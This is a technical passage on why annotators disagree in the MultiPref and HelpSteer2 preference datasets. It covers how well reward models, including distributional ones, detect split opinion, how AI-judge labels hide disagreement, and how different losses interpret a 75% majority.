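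These rates alone do not show that annotators have different tastes. If four annotators each independently chose the better answer 88% of the time, at least one would choose the worse answer on 40% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the diverging pairs and attributed 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2 at least partly to the length or detail of the answers. About a fifth involved a prompt with more than one reasonable interpretation. Errors in an answer, which annotators may have missed or weighed differently, contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

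They conclude from this that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotation errors. This is plausible, but it rests on the researchers' own reading of the answers, not on the annotators' reasons. When three of the researchers labelled the causes of another 50 disagreements from each dataset, they agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). A difference in length can also make two answers harder to compare, even when people don't differ in whether they prefer long or short ones.

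Even so, the findings count against treating every dissenting label as a mistake. For example, HelpSteer2 includes a prompt to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer describes the server in the first person, and the other imitates its command line. An annotator who prefers the first answer has not necessarily made an error that a noise-tolerant loss should discount.

### Whether reward models notice a split

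A logistic reward model trained on all the individual judgements should give two answers similar rewards when opinion is evenly divided between them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They measured the probability that a model would rate a random pair with significantly diverging preferences as more divided than a random pair with high agreement, where guessing gives 0.5. They also measured how often the models agreed with individual annotators about the better answer.

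| Reward model | Detecting splits, MultiPref | Detecting splits, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Logistic, all judgements | 0.438 | 0.489 | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Regression, all judgements | – | 0.481 | – | 67.5% |
| Mean and variance, graded labels | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Distribution over ratings | – | 0.648 | – | 65.9% |

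The models with a single score did no better than guessing, even when their training data contained the dissenting judgements. The logistic curve is probably not the cause. Its best gap between two scores is the log-odds of the majority, so a model that could predict the majority's size from the text would have done well on this test. Regression, which uses a squared loss, also failed in the same way. More likely, the models, trained on datasets of only about 10,000 pairs, learned which features annotators tend to like but not which features divide them.

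The most successful models give each answer a distribution instead of a score. One predicts a mean and variance and learns from the full range of labels, including ties and slight preferences. Another predicts how many annotators would give each rating from 1 to 5. Both detected splits better, though 0.648 is still far from reliable. An older version of the mean-and-variance model, trained only on which answer won, detected splits somewhat less well (0.549 and 0.573), and its accuracy fell to 53.3% and 57.4%.

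Graded labels help because a forced choice cannot distinguish a mild preference shared by most annotators from a split between annotators with strong opposing preferences. Suppose the difference that annotators perceive between A and B follows a normal distribution, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 1 in one case, and mean 1 and standard deviation 4 in the other. With the cut-offs that Zhang and colleagues use, annotators would answer as follows.

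| | A significantly better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B significantly better | A wins a forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild preference | 11% | 30% | 37% | 19% | 4% | 60% |
| Split opinion | 45% | 10% | 10% | 9% | 27% | 60% |

Forced choices give any loss the same data in both cases. With graded answers, the two cases are easy to tell apart after a few dozen judgements. To infer the difference from the text of a new pair, a reward model needs to have been trained on graded judgements of many similar pairs.

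Labels from AI judges can also hide disagreement between people. Using a standard prompt for comparing chatbots, Zhang and colleagues found that a language model named a winner in 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs with high agreement and 73.8% of those with diverging preferences, compared with 42.6% of the pairs that most annotators called a tie. When people disagreed over whether the model should have complied with a request, the judge favoured the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A dataset labelled by such a judge would record one side of the disagreement as a clear preference.

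### What an annotator means by a choice

If 75 of 100 raters choose summary A of the flatmate post, at least four explanations are possible. Every rater may find A somewhat better and choose it with 75% probability. The raters may all apply one criterion, such as whether the summary includes the question, and get it wrong a quarter of the time. Half of them may know that A is better while the other half guess. Or 75 may always prefer A and 25 always prefer B.

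| Meaning of the choice | What the score gap should represent | Suitable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of preference | how much better A is | logistic or probit, or squared error on graded labels |
| Verdict on one criterion | only that A is ahead | hinge, or a symmetric loss such as the sigmoid |
| Knowledge mixed with guesses | how much better A is to those who know | logistic with an allowance for lapses |
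| Split between groups | a compromise, or a separate score for each group | logistic or squared for average win rates, or a mixture of models |

The losses in the last column would produce very different gaps from the same 75%. The logistic loss sets the gap at 1.10. The hinge loss sets it at its margin. The sigmoid loss keeps widening it, which is reasonable if the other 25 raters made mistakes but not if they have different needs. If half the raters are guessing, 75% is the highest rate any answer can reach, so the loss that allows for lapses also widens the gap without limit.

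One binary label per pair is not enough to distinguish between these four explanations. Collecting one choice each from more people would not help, because two randomly chosen raters would agree 62.5% of the time under all four.

Asking the same raters twice would distinguish some of these explanations for a 75% majority. Assuming they don't remember their first answer, raters would repeat it 62.5% of the time if each chooses A with 75% probability, 75% of the time if half know the answer and half guess, and every time if they belong to fixed groups with different preferences. A 62.5% repeat rate could reflect either strength of preference or errors in applying a criterion. Across pairs, majorities should grow with the difference in quality if choices reflect strength of preference, but stay near 75% if raters apply a criterion with a constant error rate. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 collect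 judgements of each pair from different annotators, so neither includes the repeated choices needed to measure repeat rates.
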